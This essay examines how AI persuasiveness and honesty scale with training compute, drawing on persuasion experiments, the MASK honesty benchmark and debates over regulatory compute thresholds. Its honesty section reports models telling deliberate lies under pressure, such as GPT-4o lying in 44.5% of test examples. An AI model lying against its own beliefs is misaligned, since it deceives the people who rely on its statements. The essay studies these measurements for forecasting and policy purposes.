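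A log-linear curve has no ceiling, although *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, described the log-linear result as a sign of an "imminent ceiling". The results on task completion, meaning whether a message was coherent, on topic and argued for the assigned side, are better evidence for a ceiling. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they completed the task more often, and model size no longer had a significant effect once the researchers adjusted for this. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores, so larger models can't improve on them. The researchers caution that they did not design the experiment to establish this mechanism.

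### Thousands of readers but only 24 models

An AIC difference of 9.4 would normally be strong evidence against the log-linear form, but the calculation treats every reader as an independent data point. The AIC and BIC values together imply about 19,500 data points, which matches the number of people who read an AI message. Their answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points.

People who read messages from the same model do not provide independent evidence about the curve, because their responses all reflect whatever makes that model better or worse than its size would suggest. In the preregistered analysis, scatter around the curve had a standard deviation of 0.98 points between models and 3.42 points between individual messages.

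The correction is largest for the four biggest models, which had about 2,400 readers each. Sampling error alone gives each of their averages a variance of 0.37. Adding the variation between models and between messages (averaged over 30 messages) raises it to 1.7. Evidence from these models should therefore get about a fifth of the weight it has under AIC. The 14 smallest models had about 350 readers each, and their evidence should get about two-thirds of its AIC weight.

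As a rough estimate, this would reduce the log-logistic form's AIC lead over the log-linear form from 9.4 to between 0.5 and 5.5, depending on which models account for the better fit. The correction is uncertain because the 95% interval for the scatter between models runs from 0.11 to 1.77 points. A proper comparison would fit every form with random effects for models and messages.

Cross-validation avoids much of this problem by leaving out whole models. Under it, the log-logistic form leads the log-linear form by only 0.07 points. With this many readers, sampling error alone would typically put a model's average about 1.4 points from even a perfect curve. The data therefore rule out the saturating-growth form but barely distinguish among the other four.

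### Conversations and training compute

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations instead of single messages. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The analysis of scale covered 17 base models spanning almost five orders of magnitude in compute, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok 3.

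The values on the paper's "effective compute" axis (the horizontal one) are 6ND for nearly all the open-weight models. They include no correction for better training methods, so they are raw training compute in the sense used here. The values for closed models are outside estimates.

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line and a generalized additive model (GAM) to the models' persuasive effects and compared the two fits by leave-one-out expected log predictive density. They kept the line because the GAM did not predict significantly better. They repeated the comparison separately for the open models they had given the same chat training and for the models with their developers' own post-training.

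| Models | Gain per decade of compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

This is good evidence that persuasiveness rises with compute when post-training stays the same, but much weaker evidence that the trend is straight. The scale analysis had only 22 entries, including repeated tests of the same model, and a GAM fitted to so few points can easily miss a moderate bend.

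The interval for the developers' own versions includes both negative slopes and a gain of 1.85 points per tenfold increase in compute. Random errors of a factor of two in the compute estimates would reduce the slope by only about 12%. Differences in post-training are a more likely explanation for the low estimate. Two versions of GPT-4o presumably had the same pre-training compute, but the older moved attitudes by 8.6 points and the newer by 11.8. The newer version beat Grok 3, which moved attitudes by 9.1 points with an estimated 12 times as much compute.

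In a direct comparison, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain.

### Why the two studies suggest different shapes

The average slopes of the two studies are compatible. Ten times as many parameters means ten times the compute if the amount of training data stays the same, and 100 times the compute if the data grow in proportion. The single-message slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters therefore corresponds to 1.5 to 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a range that includes the conversation study's slope of 1.83.

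Part of the disagreement about shape comes from the tests the researchers used. A more flexible curve did not beat a straight line in either study. A curve that levels off came out ahead only when the single-message study also fitted specific forms with a ceiling. The conversation study compared only a line and a GAM, so it didn't test a logistic form directly.

The range of model sizes also differs between the studies at both ends. The single-message study included models with as few as 70 million parameters, and the smallest models often failed to write a usable argument. Persuasiveness can rise quickly as models gain this ability and then rise more slowly, which would produce an S-shaped curve. The smallest model in the conversation study had seven times as many parameters as the smallest in the single-message study, so more of this early rise may lie below the conversation study's range.

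GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are at the top of the single-message curve, and they are the only two models on it with their developers' own post-training. If that training made them less persuasive than models of their size could be, the curve would seem to level off too early. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because reducing persuasiveness would probably also damage abilities such as creative writing. But the two versions of GPT-4o show that post-training can change persuasiveness by several points, even when no one is trying to suppress it.

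The results also depend on the assumed size of these two models. If they have 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the log-logistic and logistic forms have an AIC 15 to 25 points lower than the alternatives. The two models' points move to the right while their persuasive effects stay the same, so the top of the curve becomes flatter.

Conversation may also let a stronger model use more of its abilities, since a long exchange can contain dozens of facts and a short message only a few. In the conversation study, dialogue was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Researchers would need to run both formats across the full range of models to test whether the format changes the shape of the curve.

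### Speed, facts and lasting effects

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. These results can't extend the earlier compute curve because the issues, prompts and control group were different.

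Test conditions can substantially change a model's score. When the researchers limited AI replies to about 50 words and made people wait about 90 seconds for each one, the effect fell by 4.2 points. Based on the conversation study's pooled slope, making up that loss would take over 400 times as much training compute.

The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is one possible reason for a log-linear trend, because persuasiveness would rise linearly with z if the number of claims grew as a power of compute. The trend would eventually have to slow, because people can take in only so many claims in one conversation. But the number of claims also depends on the prompt and post-training, so its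 relationship with compute needs separate evidence.

The height of the curve also depends on when researchers measure attitudes. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who were surveyed again. If the effects of all models shrank by the same proportion, a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute would fall to about 0.2. The curve would then be much flatter for a regulator concerned about lasting changes in opinion than for one concerned about the final days of an election campaign.

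### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The test puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press statement that the truth would undermine. It then asks the model about the same fact several times without that pressure, to establish what the model believes. The test counts the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts these neutral answers, and as an error of knowledge if it is false but matches them.

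Across 27 models, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with training compute, while honesty had a correlation of −0.60. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' rank order on the two measures, so it is the same for a straight line, a logistic curve or any other curve that always rises. It shows the direction of a trend but not its shape or slope. If the 27 models were independent, a rough 95% interval for the honesty correlation would run from −0.8 to −0.3. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models belong to the same families.

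The way the benchmark calculates honesty may explain some of the decline. The score is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and a model can't lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. If two models both lie in 40% of the cases where they have a consistent belief, but the smaller model has one in 50% of examples and the larger in 90%, they lie in 20% and 36% of all examples. The larger model's honesty score is then 16 points lower, although its tendency to lie is the same. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models held consistent beliefs more often. Plotting the rate of lying only for examples where the model has a consistent belief would be more informative.

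The conclusion that scale alone does not make models more honest is well supported, but the data don't show that extra compute causes dishonesty. The conversation study puts both GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a curve based on compute alone must give them the same score. However, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples and the Llama model in 28.0%.

Changes made after pre-training can also have large effects. An instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12 points and Llama 2 13B's by 9. Training small add-on modules to shift the models' internal activity towards honest answers raised the scores by 7 and 13 points, respectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it wrote raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%.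 None of these methods required repeating pre-training, so the gains would appear as vertical jumps on a plot against pre-training compute.

Some tests that seem to measure honesty mostly measure knowledge. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores on it first fell as models grew, then rose with still larger models, a U-shaped trend. In their 2024 paper "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues warn against presenting such gains as progress in safety. A safety score that closely tracks general ability is easy to forecast from compute, but the forecast may be a poor guide to how a model will behave when it has an incentive to deceive.

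A rate of bad behaviour also leaves out how much harm each instance does. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even if misalignment becomes rarer, expected harm can rise as models become able to do more damage. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute halves the rate of lying but triples the average harm from a lie, expected harm rises by 50%, even though a curve fitted to the rate would fall.

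### Working backwards from risk to compute

A regulator may want to know how much compute it takes to reach a certain level of risk. This is inverse prediction. For a straight line y = a + bz and a risk limit y*, the answer is

z* = (y* − a) / b

and the compute is 10^(z*) FLOP. For a logistic curve with floor f, height L, midpoint m and steepness k, it is

z* = m + (1/k) ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (y* − f) / L

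If the limit is above the logistic curve's ceiling, there is no answer, because no amount of compute reaches it.

Inverse prediction is very sensitive to errors when the slope is shallow. If the line is wrong by e points, the estimated compute is wrong by a factor of 10^(e/b), where b is the slope in points per decade of compute. On the steep part of the invented four-choice test, where scores rise by about 25 points per decade, a 1-point error changes the estimated compute by about 10%. At 1.59 points per decade, the same error changes it by a factor of more than four.

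An error in the slope can distort the estimated compute threshold even more. Suppose we know that the average model at 10²⁵ FLOP moves attitudes by 9 points, and a regulator sets a limit of 12 points. The table uses the three slopes from the conversation study to estimate how much training compute the average model would need to cross that limit.

| Slope used | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Range from the slope's 95% interval |
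|---|---|---|
| Same chat training | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| All models | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Developers' own post-training | 2 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ to no upper limit |

For all models together, the upper end of the range is 25 times the lower end. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year in 2024, and at that rate developers would take more than two years to cross the range. The last row has no upper limit because its interval includes slopes of zero and below, at which the line would never reach 12 points. All these ranges are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the height at 10²⁵ FLOP and about whether the trend is straight.

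To allow for uncertainty in the fitted line's height as well, we can draw a confidence band around the line and find where the band's edges cross the risk limit. The upper edge crosses first and gives the lower estimate of compute. If the lower edge never crosses, there is no upper estimate.

The functional form can matter as much as the slope. In the single-message study, the preregistered log-linear slope implies that a model would need about 1.5 trillion parameters to be 2 points more persuasive than a model with 300 billion. With the log-logistic curve, even 30 trillion parameters would not be enough. The two forms have similar cross-validation errors, so the data don't show which forecast is more accurate.

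A regulator might also care more about the first model to cross the limit than about the average model. If the average at 10²⁵ FLOP is 9 points and models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 2% of models at that compute would be above 12 points. A curve for a high percentile, such as the one Zhang and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, would then be more useful.

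### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

These uncertainties make it hard to justify an exact compute threshold, but a threshold can be useful without marking the exact point where models become dangerous. Much of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute is practical. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, while most evaluations require a finished model. It costs little to calculate, and cloud providers can help verify it without revealing a developer's secrets. A threshold is also hard to evade, because training with less compute usually produces a less capable model. And because compute is expensive, the rules mostly affect companies that can afford to comply.

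Measuring persuasion directly is much more expensive. If individual answers vary as much as they did in the single-message study, estimating one model's effect to within about 2 points would take roughly 1,800 readers and 1,800 people in a control group. Asking participants for their views beforehand would reduce this number, but a regulator would still need a separate experiment for each model. The regulator can use compute to help decide which models are worth testing.

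The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, raised this in 2024 and also argued that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real challenges but think she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. They would use compute mainly as a first filter, but would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone if regulators could remove any that proved unnecessary.

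The persuasion data partly support using compute as a first filter, since among models with the same chat training, those with more compute were reliably more persuasive. But post-training mattered at least as much among the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. On the conversation study's pooled slope, the difference between the two GPT-4o versions was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 160, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,900. Both versions are above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a filter at that level would catch them but could not show which one needed stronger safeguards.

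A small model that becomes dangerous after post-training is a more serious problem for a compute filter. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The Llama model was trained with about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the European threshold. However, the gain came from adding a version of GPT-4o that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, so the complete system depended on a model above the threshold. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations, which needs no second model at run time, added only 0.26 points on average, a gain that was not statistically significant.

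A compute threshold is even less informative for honesty. Models trained with similar compute can lie at very different rates, and small changes after training can shift those rates a lot. Compute may still help identify models whose dishonesty would do more harm, because more capable models are likely to have more users and more responsibility.

The shape of the curve also affects how long the advantage from extra compute lasts. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers who keep increasing their spending on compute with developers on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better hardware and training methods. The gap between the two groups eventually closes on any metric that rises with compute toward an upper limit, but it keeps growing on a metric that rises linearly with z.

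The disputed shape of the persuasion curve therefore affects who is likely to have the most persuasive models. Suppose one developer quadruples its compute every year while another keeps its compute constant, and both benefit equally from better methods. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the first gains about 1 point a year on the second. If persuasion levels off, the second eventually catches up. Persuasion must level off eventually, because agreement can't exceed 100, but neither experiment shows whether this will happen soon enough to matter for current policy.

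For some dangers, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues argue that developers on fixed budgets may eventually reach such levels too, in which case restrictions on compute would delay the spread of the ability but not prevent it. For example, if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, an ability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 10²⁵ about two years later. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would still cover models with that ability, but it would also regulate many more developers.
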